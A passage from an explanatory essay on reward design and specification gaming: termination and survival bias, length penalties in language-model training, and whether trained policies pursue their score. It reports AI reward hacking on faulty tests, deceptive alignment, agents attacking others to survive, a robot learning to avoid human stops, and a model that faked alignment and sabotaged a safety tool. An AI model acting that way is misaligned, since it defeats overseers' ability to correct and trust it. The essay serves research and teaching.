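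But a check on the final state is still a proxy, and several of the failures described earlier would have passed one. The sorting program that returned an empty list passed a test of its finished output. The flipped Lego block would pass a final check that its bottom face was high enough. Such a check also ignores how the agent reached the final state, so a delivery robot that knocks over a shelf but arrives on time gets the full score. Skalse and colleagues' theorem on hackable proxies also applies to sparse rewards.

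Sparsity can even make an exploit more likely to take over. Suppose 1 candidate in 1,000 succeeds honestly and 1 in 100 fools the checker. The first candidate to score is then an exploiter 91% of the time, and the search builds on it because everything else has scored zero. If hints raised the rate of honest success to 1 in 10 and left the exploit rate unchanged, that figure would drop to 9%. Real hints may well create new exploits, so they could make a takeover more or less likely, depending on rates that a designer seldom knows before training starts.

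The case for a sparse score is therefore strongest when the checker is hard to fool and the policy already succeeds fairly often, as a capable language model does on problems with a verifiable answer. When the checker is weak or success is very rare, leaving out the hints removes the loops but gives the search more time to find a flaw in the checker before it finds a solution. A designer can at least inspect the first few candidates that score, since the search will copy them.

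## When ending the episode carries a hidden reward

The corridor robot stops collecting reward when it falls into the pit or reaches the goal. Designers often don't consider what ending the episode is worth, but the mathematics assigns it a value anyway. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual convention. After the last step, the agent enters an *absorbing state*, which it can never leave and where every step earns zero. The return is then the same whether the sum stops at the last real step or continues forever.

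A reward of zero for ending the episode is neutral only if the agent would have received zero total reward by continuing. If each further step carries a penalty, the agent avoids those penalties by ending the episode, and if each step carries a positive reward, it loses those rewards.

### A constant added to every step

Suppose the designer adds a constant $c$ to the reward at every step. An episode of $T$ steps then returns an extra $cT$, so for any policy

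$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t + c)\Big] = J(\pi) + c\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[T]$$

If every episode has the same length, adding a constant $c$ to the reward at each step raises every policy's return by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. The order also stays the same in discounted tasks that never end, where every policy gains $c/(1-\gamma)$. But if a policy can affect how long its episodes last, a positive $c$ favours long episodes and a negative $c$ favours short ones.

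Suppose the robot in the corridor receives a reward of $c$ per step and a bonus $B$ for reaching the goal, with the usual limit of twenty steps.

| Reward per step | Into the pit (1 step) | Straight to the goal (5 steps) | Pacing (20 steps) | Going straight to the goal is best if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | $B-5$ | −20 | $B > 4$ |
| 0 | 0 | $B$ | 0 | $B > 0$ |
| +1 | 1 | $B+5$ | 20 | $B > 15$ |

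Designers often subtract a point per step to encourage speed. Here that penalty makes jumping into the pit the best policy unless the bonus exceeds 4.

A learner that starts with random moves may still learn to end the episode early, even if the bonus is large enough to make reaching the goal the better choice. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, the bonus is 10, there is no time limit, and the robot tosses a fair coin in every cell. If it moves left from cell 0, its return is −1. If it moves right, it takes nine steps on average to reach one end or the other and finds the goal a third of the time, for an expected return of about −5.7. The policy gradient therefore makes the jump more likely at first, although a robot that always moved right would earn 5. The first update at cell 0 would favour moving right only if the bonus exceeded 24.

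The threshold of 15 in the bottom row applies only to the fixed tables. A robot that can count its steps scores even higher by pacing before it finishes, however large the bonus, as was also true with the points for entering cell 2.

The repair follows from the rule that terminal potentials must be zero in potential-based shaping. On the last step, the designer replaces $c$ with $c/(1-\gamma)$, the discounted value of receiving $c$ forever. Every episode then gains the same discounted total, however long it lasts.

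Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, tested the effect by offsetting the rewards in simulated control tasks until they were always positive or always negative. One task was to balance a double pendulum. With one learning algorithm, the average return over twelve runs was 8,662 with positive rewards and 35 with negative ones, which fits a pendulum that falls almost at once. Kobayashi's remedy deliberately sets the value of ending below what the learner would otherwise estimate. It raised the return with negative rewards to 8,132, though on a reaching task with another algorithm it did slightly worse than the zero convention. (Kobayashi also remarks that an offset leaves the best policy unchanged. That is true only when the policy can't affect the length of the episode.)

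### Survival bias and termination bias

In *adversarial imitation learning*, the sign of the reward may come from a formula chosen without considering how episodes end. A classifier, the *discriminator*, learns to distinguish an expert's actions from the policy's, and the policy receives more reward for actions that look like the expert's. Let $D$ be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert. Two common rewards that rise with $D$ are $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative and so favours staying in the episode, and $\log D$, which is never positive and so favours leaving it. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call these effects *survival bias* and *termination bias*.

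Kostrikov and colleagues give a three-state example. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 to the goal. The policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. Half of the policy's moves are from 1 to 2, the same share as the expert's, so an ideal discriminator gives that move $D = 1/2$. The final move makes up half of the expert's moves but only a quarter of the policy's, so it gets $D = 2/3$. The expert never moves back, so that move gets $D = 0$. With natural logarithms, the positive formula gives a reward of 0.69 for each move from 1 to 2, 1.10 for the final move and 0 for the move back. At a discount factor of 0.99, the total reward is 2.44 for the detour and 1.78 for the expert's route.

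A better discriminator would not solve this. Jena and colleagues imagine one that gives a reward of $R$ for every expert action and nothing for any other. One step from the goal, the agent can finish and receive $R$, or it can alternate forever between a wrong move and a right one, for a discounted return of $R\,\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$. The loop gives the higher return once $\gamma$ exceeds 0.618, and designers usually set $\gamma$ close to 1.

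The negative formula can produce apparent success without any imitation. Jena and colleagues fixed $D$ at 0.5, so that every step gave the same negative reward and the demonstrations had no influence. In the simpler grid tasks, where reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode, the agent still learned to reach it.

Jena and colleagues favour a *neutral* reward, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which can be positive or negative. With a perfect discriminator, each wrong move receives a negative reward, so looping is no longer rewarded. But Kostrikov and colleagues point out that early in training the discriminator easily recognises the agent's moves, so this reward is mostly negative and agents often learn to end the episode.

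Their own repair is to learn a reward $r_a$ for the absorbing state instead of assuming zero. The discriminator compares how much time the expert and the policy spend there, and the return from the final step becomes

$$R_T = r(s_T,a_T) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,r_a$$

If the expert finishes quickly, being finished looks like expert behaviour and earns a high reward. If the expert keeps going, it earns a low one. (In practice, computing the sum directly from this formula was less stable than learning it step by step.)

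Jena and colleagues object that an episode can end in several ways. In one of their tasks, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. All four lead to the same absorbing state. At $\gamma = 0.99$, $r_a$ counts 99 times over, so this shared reward can outweigh the difference between the right door and a wrong one. In three tasks with misleading endings, both the learned absorbing reward and the always-negative formula led to poor policies. The comparison used three random seeds and a modified version of Kostrikov and colleagues' algorithm, so it is better evidence about the idea than about the original software. A designer who can label the endings could give each kind its own absorbing state, but the labels would already give the learner part of the definition of success.

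In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built a diagnostic task that isolates the bias. An agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third, which ends the episode. The reward is +1 per step in one version, so staying is best, and −1 per step in the other, so leaving is best. They tested three implementations of the same imitation algorithm. Two matched the expert when staying was right but did worse than random when leaving was right. The third had the opposite bias. Someone who tested an implementation on only one version of the task could have mistaken its bias for skill.

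I read the later results in Wang (2021), *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, as support for the constant-shift argument, though some seem to count against it. The positive formula worked in all six simulated control tasks tested, while the neutral one failed completely in three. But those three were walking and hopping tasks in which a fall ends the episode, so a bias towards survival helps. The negative formula succeeded only in HalfCheetah and Reacher, whose episodes have a fixed length, so the sign of the reward should make no difference. All eight formulas that Wang tried did well in both. I also take these results as a warning that popular benchmarks can hide survival bias, because the bias can improve performance on them.

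### True endings and time limits

An episode can also end at an arbitrary cutoff set by the experimenter. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for reinforcement learning, calls this *truncation* and distinguishes it from *termination*, where something in the task ends the episode. Its example is a racing car that would crash just after the finish line. The driving is good if the race really ends at the line, because the crash never happens, but if only training stops there, the policy has learned to crash.

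In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) propose a separate remedy for each case. If the limit belongs to the task, the policy's input should include the time remaining. In their smallest example, an agent can wait in state A for 0 points or jump to state B for 1 point, after which it loses a point on every step. The best policy waits and jumps on the last step. A policy whose only input is the current state can't single out the last step, so the best such policy never jumps.

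They also gave the remaining time to a simulated one-legged hopper, which earns reward for moving forward. In episodes of 300 steps, it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, and would have fallen had the simulation continued. Sims's creatures similarly gained from falling within a ten-second trial. Without the remaining time as an input and without discounting, the hopper sometimes stood still and collected its bonus for staying alive, which is survival bias in a task with a hand-written reward.

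If the task has no natural end, the remedy is to stop counting the cutoff as one. Many reinforcement-learning methods *bootstrap*: they update the value of a state using the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state. At a true ending the second part is zero. At a time limit, Pardo and colleagues keep it:

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at a true ending} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit} \end{cases}$$

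where $y$ is the target for the update and $\hat v(s')$ is the estimated value of the next state. With this change, a hopper trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million, about two simulated hours. The method depends on a good estimate of what would have happened next. An evolutionary search that scores whole trials has no such estimate, so its designer would have to lengthen the trials or vary when they end.

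The distinction also matters when a person ends the episode. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a study of robot learning, an expert can stop a robot that is about to make a mistake. When the training program recorded each stop as a true ending, the robot learned to cause fewer stops even with the fine-tuning reward set to zero, because a stop cut off the other rewards it could have collected. The remedy was to record stops as truncations. Fewer stops could simply mean that the robot drove better, but recording stops as true endings would also favour a policy that avoided them by other means. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) deliberately makes the opposite choice. Its agent learns the probability that an outside observer, such as an uncomfortable passenger in a self-driving car, will interrupt it, and plans around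 that probability.

### Length penalties and cut-off responses in language models

A language model usually ends its own episode by producing an end-of-response token, so episode length is part of the policy's behaviour, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out. Any part of the score that grows with length acts like the constant $c$.

The KL penalty for drifting from the original model can unintentionally discourage long responses. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) observes that this penalty applies at every token, so longer responses accumulate more of it, which can keep a model from learning to reason at length. Adding a length bonus consistently produced longer and more detailed reasoning, which otherwise emerged only in some settings.

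Rewards for individual reasoning steps have the opposite effect, encouraging longer responses. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), responses grew out of control when training kept the reasoning rewards but dropped the length penalty. With a reward for the final answer alone, responses shrank to almost nothing, even without a length penalty. The paper attributes this to terse answers already earning the outcome reward, so shrinking responses don't prove that there is a hidden per-step penalty.

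Deliberate length penalties can produce termination bias directly. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that suggests search queries. A fixed length penalty first led it to answer with little visible reasoning. As the penalty continued, the reasoning disappeared and the suggestions were no longer grounded in the user's data. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) scores a response that exceeds the length limit at −1, below a wrong answer, because about 10% of the model's outputs had run on repetitively. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. On a hard problem, further reasoning might have a 30% chance of success and a 30% chance of hitting the limit, for an expected score of 0, while a quick guess that is right 5% of the time would have an expected score of 0.05.

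*FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, avoids this by penalising length only when the agent finishes and succeeds, so failing sooner brings no gain. A correct solution that hits a limit receives a reward of 0.5. The penalty must therefore leave a finished success with more than 0.5, or the agent would earn more reward by running into the limit than by stopping.

A reward table can also favour delay. In *MAGE* (2026), a language agent earns 10 for a win, −10 for a loss and 0 for an episode with no clear result. Ignoring the other penalties, an agent with less than an even chance of winning would therefore score higher on average by leaving the game undecided. This incentive is inferred from the table, and no one has reported agents acting on it in that work.

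Another option is *masking*, which leaves cut-off responses out of the update. It resembles Pardo and colleagues' remedy in refusing to treat the cutoff as a failure, but it discards the response instead of estimating what would have followed. The evidence on masking is mixed:

- In *ScienceIDE* (2026), which trains agents on scientific code, the number of turns per episode fell from 32 to 24 with masking. Without it, the number rose from 35 to 50 and the run collapsed.
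- In *What Broke & Why* (2026), many good responses were long enough to hit the limit. Masking threw away most of the batch and learning stalled, and the fix was to raise the limit.
- In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), about 40% of responses hit the limit at first. Penalising them shortened the responses and did not prevent later gains.

These are different models on different tasks, so the results don't rank the methods. A plausible reason for the disagreement is that a cutoff sometimes interrupts useful work and sometimes interrupts rambling, and a single rule treats both alike. (A coding model that ends a test run early to make it count as a pass is doing something else, since it stops the evaluator and not its own episode.)

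### Death for an ideal agent

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the value of death to an idealised agent that no computer could run. By death they mean only that the agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions. The probabilities that the agent's model assigns to its next observation may add up to less than 1, and they interpret the shortfall as the probability of death. They prove that such an agent behaves exactly as if death led to an absorbing state with zero reward, even though its model doesn't specify that reward.

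Their main results concern an agent that knows its environment perfectly and has an action that would kill it immediately and with certainty. That action has a value of 0. If rewards are never negative and some other action has positive value, the agent avoids death. If all rewards are negative, every way of surviving has negative value, so the agent chooses death. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] is enough to switch the agent from avoiding death to choosing it, because the shift changes every reward except the implicit zero for death. If the designer models death as an explicit state and shifts its reward too, the agent's preference stays the same.

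The assumptions limit how far the theorems apply to real systems. If rewards can be positive or negative, the agent compares the value of the best future it can expect with zero, so whether it prefers to die may depend on the situation. The agent is also defined as maximising expected reward, whereas a trained policy only has behaviours that scored well. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent would destroy itself once it could. They concede that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous and that giving it a safe way to die would be hard.

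An ideal agent that has to learn about its environment has a further problem because it can never observe its own death. Suppose it starts out undecided between a safe world and one that kills it with probability 10% at each step. After surviving 20 steps, it assigns about 89% probability to the safe world. If the world is the deadly one, only 12% of such agents survive that long, but all of them have become more confident that they are safe. Ordinary training avoids this problem because the training program records the fatal episodes and updates the policy from them.

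### Death without a score

In open-ended evolution, nobody assigns a reward value to death. An organism that dies before it reproduces leaves no descendants, so heritable traits that cause early death become rarer. A designer cannot reverse this effect by subtracting a constant from each step's reward, because there is no such reward.

A simulated robot's death is different because its policy survives. When the corridor robot falls into the pit, the training program starts a new episode with the same parameters. If the robot loses a point for each step and gets no bonus for reaching the goal, a genetic algorithm will produce the most offspring from the robots that fall in soonest, because they lose the fewest points.

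Open-ended selection, too, favours survival only to the extent that it leads to more copies. Suppose one kind of organism has three offspring in a season and then dies, while another has one offspring each season and lives on. The first kind triples each season and the second only doubles, so the short-lived kind takes over.

Neither evolutionary search nor reinforcement learning makes self-preservation inevitable. A score that rises with every step favours policies that prolong their training episodes. Such a policy may not represent its own death, and it may not resist being switched off in a situation that training never included. A system can also learn self-preserving behaviour from another source, without any reward for long episodes.

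*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) may describe a case of this in language models. The experiment placed models in a simulated world where agents spend energy at every step and die when it runs out. The prompts described the world and the available actions but did not set survival as a goal. In one test, two agents with little energy stood side by side with no food available. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials, and two Gemini models did so in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. When the prompt described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate dropped to 17%.

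The percentages and their spread are consistent with six trials per condition, so GPT-4o's drop is from five attacks to one. The experiment did not select or train the models based on whether they survived. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to the models' earlier training on large amounts of text, but did not test this by varying that training.

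## Does a policy come to pursue the score that selected it?

A policy can score well without representing its score, just as it can prolong its episodes without representing its own death. It can also represent the score without aiming at it.

Suppose the corridor has a flag at cell 5, and reaching the flag earns a point. Three robots reach it every time from cell 0. The first always moves right. The second looks for the flag and moves towards it. The third predicts how many points each move will lead to and picks the best. All three get the same return, so the return gives no basis for choosing between them. If the designer starts them at cell 8 of a longer corridor, the first robot moves away from the flag and the other two move left towards it.

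A different test separates the second robot from the third. The designer leaves the flag at cell 5, moves the point to cell 2, lets the robots find out about the change and starts them at cell 3. The second robot goes right to the flag and the third goes left to the point, so only the third is pursuing its score.

Suppose the second robot also has an accurate predictor of points, but the predictor has no influence on its movements. The robot then represents the score as accurately as the third robot does, but it still aims at the flag. A researcher who found the predictor inside its network would not know from that alone whether the robot used it to choose its movements.

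### What a reward does to a policy

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning will usually produce something closer to the second robot than to the third. His argument concerns policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, in which the reward is part of the update and need not be an input to the policy. The update strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded actions. If a robot puts rubbish in a bin because it recognised the rubbish and the bin, training strengthens that recognition and the tendency to act on it. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the robot already has them and they affect what it does.

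Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not favour policies that pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, then policies that pursue reward, the goal or red objects all score the same. The agent described earlier, which learned to run to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin, is an example.

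The convergence theorems that seem to count against Turner assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every situation. Under that assumption, they prove that certain learning methods eventually find the policy with the highest return, even if that policy involves seizing the button that delivers the reward. A robot that never presses the button doesn't meet the assumption, and it gets no update from pressing it. Turner adds that a capable agent that cared about tidy rooms, and understood how its training worked, would have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the agent to care about the button instead of the rooms.

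The argument doesn't cover an agent that plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward, because its designer has made reward the criterion for choosing them. In 2025, Turner conceded that language models weaken one step of the argument. A language model learns from its initial training text what reward is and that people expect AI systems to seek it. Thoughts about reward can therefore be present when reinforcement learning begins, and training can strengthen them like any others.

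He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce what he calls a *reward optimiser*, an agent that reliably prefers reward to a completed task when it can have only one. A model that exploits a faulty test doesn't necessarily meet this definition. It might have a habit of taking shortcuts, or it might treat passing the test as the task.

Hubinger and colleagues described a related problem, *mesa-optimisation*, in 2019. A training algorithm searches for policies that do well on a *base objective*, such as the return. The policy it finds may also be an optimiser, which searches over actions or plans using its own criterion, the *mesa-objective*. A table with "right" in every cell doesn't search for anything, so it has no mesa-objective. The second robot would have a mesa-objective if it compared routes and chose a route that ended at the flag. Training scores the policy's behaviour,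 so it can keep any mesa-objective that leads to high-scoring behaviour during training.

In one possible case, *deceptive alignment*, the policy understands the base objective but has a different one. It also understands that training would change it if it scored poorly, so it scores well to protect its own objective. Its high score would then show that it understood the base objective, but not that it shared that objective.

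Turner agrees with Hubinger and colleagues that selecting a policy for its score doesn't guarantee that the policy aims at that score. But Turner's argument doesn't require the policy to do any internal search. The policy could be a collection of learned responses to different situations.

### When evolution writes the learner's rewards

Some experiments separate the score that selects a learner from the reward that trains it. In 1991, Ackley and Littman gave each simulated agent two inherited neural networks, one that evaluated the agent's situation to produce a reward and one that chose actions. Only the action network learned during the agent's lifetime, using rewards from the fixed evaluation network. According to the summary in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang, 2021), mutation changed the inherited rewards between generations,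 which allowed fitness to rise. An agent's fitness affected only which networks later generations inherited.

In 2009, Singh, Lewis and Barto asked which reward makes a learner fittest, given a fitness function and a range of environments. They searched exhaustively through a set of possible rewards and found that the best one could differ from the one the fitness function would suggest. Their 2010 paper applied the idea to intrinsic motivation, where an agent finds an activity such as exploration rewarding in itself.

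Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, adapt Singh and colleagues' definition of the best reward. For a single learner, it is

$$R^* = \arg\max_R\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle L(R),\,E\rangle}\big[F(h,E)\big]$$

where $L(R)$ is a learner that maximises reward $R$, $E$ is its environment, $h$ is the series of policies it goes through as it learns, and $F$ is fitness. The best reward therefore depends on the learner. If the learner always started out with the best policy for its reward, no reward could beat fitness itself. A learner that has little time or foresight, or makes mistakes, may do better with a different reward.

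Suppose fitness in the corridor is 1 for reaching the goal in cell 5 and 0 for falling into the pit, with no time limit. The robot considers only the reward for its next move. If its reward is fitness, it learns to step from cell 4 to cell 5. But every move from cells 0 to 3 earns nothing, so it moves left or right at random there and has only a 1 in 5 chance of reaching cell 4 before it falls into the pit. If the robot instead gets a reward for every step to the right, it learns to move right everywhere and always reaches the goal. Selection on fitness would favour this second reward. But if someone later moved the goal to the robot's left, the robot would walk away from it and still collect a reward for each step.

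Animals have similar limits. Offspring may arrive long after the behaviour that led to them, and an animal can't learn from a fatal fall. An innate liking for sweet food or fear of heights can guide behaviour much sooner than its effect on fitness could.

Muszyński and colleagues tested eight possible rewards in the video game Pong. They divided the screen into three regions (behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles, and behind the learner's own paddle). Each of the eight rewards assigned a value of 0 or 1 to each region, which the learner received while the ball was there. They then selected rewards for three separate goals.

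| Goal | Reward that survived selection |
|---|---|
| Winning points | 1 while the ball is behind the opponent's paddle |
| Keeping the rally going | 1 while the ball is between the paddles or behind the opponent's |
| Losing points | 0 everywhere |

The first reward is probably what a designer would have written. The second also rewards the learner when the opponent misses, although that ends the rally. It may have worked because the learner controls only its own paddle, so it can prolong the rally only by not missing. The third reward contains no information about losing, but a player that learns nothing loses anyway. Several other rewards led to about as much losing, and the search broke ties at random, so it might have picked another.

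The best inner reward can also keep changing. Abrantes and colleagues point out that when many agents evolve together, each agent's behaviour affects the fitness of the others, so evolution has no fixed reward to converge on. For simulations, they propose that the programmer give every agent a reward based on the survival and reproduction of its genes, including copies in its relatives. In two simple environments, agents trained on this reward survived and reproduced better than those from a leading evolutionary algorithm. This method aligns the reward with fitness, but a policy trained on that reward does not necessarily pursue it.

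### The argument from human evolution

Humans are the most discussed example of evolved learners that pursue something other than their fitness. The argument from their case to AI systems is:

1. Natural selection favoured genetic fitness.
2. Humans do not aim at genetic fitness.
3. Training an AI system resembles natural selection in the relevant way.
4. Therefore, a trained system may not aim at the score that selected it.

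Here, fitness usually means *inclusive genetic fitness*, which counts the genes an individual passes on through its own offspring and through relatives, weighted by how closely they are related. A human shares on average half of their genes by descent with a sibling and an eighth with a first cousin.

*Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a published debate from 2023, quotes Nate Soares's version of the argument. It starts from apes that ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They could not have reasoned about genetic fitness. When their descendants became able to reason about it, they still enjoyed the same things, and they invented condoms.

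Kaj Sotala objects that fitness measures how strongly selection acts and is not a target that evolution consistently pursued. In some bacteria, for example, selection may favour producing a toxin and its antidote under some conditions and producing neither under others. He compares this to rewarding a Go program for winning until it wins consistently, and then rewarding it for losing.

One reply is that selection favours leaving descendants in both cases, even though different traits achieve this, just as a Go program needs different tactics against different opponents. Sotala argues that evolution also differs from Go training because early animals lacked the intelligence to pursue fitness directly, whereas a Go program can pursue a winning board position from the start of training. Evolution instead gave those animals many separate drives, some only indirectly related to reproduction.

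In the published debate, the argument's defender comes to accept that evolution has no goals, because it doesn't plan or prefer one distant future to another. He therefore distinguishes two kinds of misalignment. An agent is *selection-misaligned* if the process that produced it strongly selected for one thing but the agent pursues another. It is *values-misaligned* if another agent created it and its goals conflict with its creator's. Humans can be only selection-misaligned with evolution, which is all the argument requires.

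**Do humans aim at fitness?** Soares asks readers whether they would trade their enjoyment of beautiful scenery for a mechanism that served their fitness better, and he expects most to refuse. The defender in the debate points out that few men are very interested in donating sperm, and that many people who could raise children use contraception.

Jacob Cannell, the other participant, prefers to measure the success of the species rather than of individuals. In many species only a small fraction of individuals reproduce, and evolution works through the failure of the rest. He estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species. If human brains had been badly misaligned with fitness, he argues, 10,000 years of technology and culture should not have raised human fitness so much. He also argues that a brain running on 20 watts can't calculate fitness directly,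 so the best available design pursues proxies for it.

Cannell's opponent replies that technology helps with almost any goal, so a growing population doesn't show that anyone was aiming at growth. He also expects humans to score very low on fitness once they have enough power to do whatever they want. Cannell calls this circular, because it assumes a future that hasn't happened. The opponent answers that people's stated intentions are evidence available today.

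Cannell's population figure measures score, so it does not refute the second premise, which is about aims. Humans can have high fitness without aiming at it. But his evidence does count against assuming that an agent with different aims must soon score badly. Human drives have kept fitness high through the spread of farming, cities and industry, none of which existed when most of the drives evolved.

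Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* rejects the comparison between AI training and evolution. Evolution changes genes, while most of a person's learning takes place in the brain. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Evolution makes one small change to the genes per generation, and death erases what the brain learned, apart from what culture passes on. Gradient training instead changes the network's own parameters at every update. Developers don't train a language model by raising vast numbers of learners from scratch and deleting each one.

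Pope also rejects the idea that evolution trained humans in an ancestral environment and then deployed them in a modern one. A person who grows up in a modern city learns there from the beginning. People in ancestral and modern environments are therefore more like two separate training runs of the same system. Differences in their behaviour don't show how a single trained system would behave in a new environment.

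The debate's revised argument avoids part of this objection because it requires only that strong selection for one thing can produce an agent that pursues another. But Pope can reply that evolution did this in two stages, by building a learner whose inner rewards left out fitness and which then learned from those rewards, as in Ackley and Littman's experiment. A developer who trains a policy directly on a reward uses only one stage, so the third premise depends on whether gradient training can produce an inner objective that way. Hubinger and colleagues argue that it can, but human evolution is weak evidence for this because it took two stages.

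Pope considers learning within a human lifetime a better comparison. The brain's reward system trains a person throughout life. Some people pursue the rewarding feeling itself, for example through drugs, but many also come to care about friends, children or work, and would not trade them for the feeling.

One counterexample refutes the claim that selection for a score always produces an agent that aims at it, but it doesn't show how often or how much an agent's aims differ from the score. Sotala accepts that a trained system's behaviour may differ by some unknown amount from what its training favoured. He objects to the stronger claim that evolution gives reason to expect a catastrophic difference. He argues that modern people still largely have their ancestors' drives and could explain most of their own motives to them. One critic replies that old drives can lead to radically new actions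 when knowledge changes. For example, people had always feared disease, but they only recently became able to try to eradicate one.

Soares also separates the claim that humans don't maximise fitness from his more pessimistic claim that if an AI system valued goodness only in the way humans value fitness, the future would not be particularly good. He acknowledges that the second claim is more open to dispute.

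A designer should not always want a policy to pursue its score. A policy that pursues a flawed score has a reason to look for the flaws, while one that pursues the intended task has a reason to avoid them. Programming tasks with faulty tests are a good place to look for this difference in language models, because the programs that pass the tests are not exactly the ones that do the intended task.

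### Learning what the tests miss

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained language models on programming problems using an incomplete set of tests with three known kinds of loophole. They used a complete set of tests, kept out of training, to check whether programs worked. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete tests and under 10% on the complete ones.

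They wanted to know what a model learned before it started to cheat. They saved copies of the model during training and asked each copy three questions about the same collection of programs:

- Does this program solve the problem?
- Would a limited evaluator accept it?
- Is there a specific way in which it could pass the evaluator but fail the task?

Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. Beigi and colleagues' overall score was the share of known hacks for which a copy's answers to all three questions got at least 4.

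In the main model, which has 14 billion parameters, the three abilities appeared in the order of the questions, at about steps 27, 47 and 103. Sustained cheating began at about step 164. By the end of training, about 65% of the model's programs were hacks, and the pass rate on the complete tests had fallen from a peak of 49% to 12%.

A high overall score predicted later cheating, even in copies that still rarely cheated. Copies that cheated less than 5% of the time but had high scores were cheating 37% of the time twenty steps later. Copies that already cheated 15% to 30% of the time but had low scores reached only 25%.

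At the end of training, a model with 7 billion parameters had an overall score of 62% and cheated 48% of the time, compared with 78% and 65% for the 14-billion-parameter model. (The 62% matches the figure for a base model without instruction tuning. The instruction-tuned version at 7 billion parameters scored 74%, so size may explain only part of the difference.)

These scores measure what a model can do more directly than what it aims to do. The second question mentions a limited evaluator, and the third asks for a way past it. A good human code reviewer could answer all three well without wanting to cheat. An instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters had the highest overall score in the comparison of model families, 82%, but cheated only 48% of the time.

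Beigi and colleagues also changed the reward during training, replacing the incomplete tests with the complete ones at about step 180, when the main model was cheating 40% of the time. Cheating fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the overall score stayed at about 73%. After 80 steps they brought back the incomplete tests. Sustained cheating returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The model had evidently kept much of what it needed to cheat during the period when it rarely cheated.

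An agent that aimed at reward would behave this way, but so would one with no such aim. Training on the reward continued after each change, so it could have weakened a habit of cheating and then strengthened it again. When the researchers closed two of the three kinds of loophole, the model shifted towards the one that remained, and both explanations fit that result too.

To separate the explanations, researchers would have to stop the updates, tell the model which behaviour now earned reward, and see whether it departed from the task to earn the reward. Beigi and colleagues continued the updates and did not tell the model about the changes. Even a test without those problems could mislead, because a model might treat being told what earns reward as an instruction.

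The model's written reasoning shows that by step 200 it usually wasn't mistaking a hack for a correct solution. The reasoning described known hacks as correct solutions in 82% of cases at step 40 but in only 14% at step 200, when it acknowledged in 74% of cases that the program was wrong.

The reasoning doesn't show why the model submitted such programs anyway. Turner points out that even an explicit mention of reward is ambiguous. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating something it read about AI systems. It may also want reward as a means to another goal, or for its own sake.

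Beigi and colleagues also identified patterns of activity inside the model corresponding to the three abilities. Removing these patterns reduced the cheating rate by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary coding fell only from 61% to 59%. This suggests that the abilities help cause the cheating as well as predict it. But removing the patterns also increased ordinary failures and made it less common for the model to write honest programs that passed the incomplete tests but only some of the complete ones. The patterns therefore seem to affect how the model deals with tests in general, which is broader than a desire for reward.

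### How cheating spread to other misconduct

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere. They gave a pretrained model hints about how to exploit the scoring, then trained it in real programming environments. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model cheated as expected, but it also considered harmful goals, cooperated with imagined criminals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment.

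The researchers had not trained the model to do any of these things. The reward selected for cheating on programming tasks, and the other behaviour emerged with it. This is hard to explain if the model had learned only to pursue its score, because sabotaging a safety tool did not raise its score on the programming tasks.

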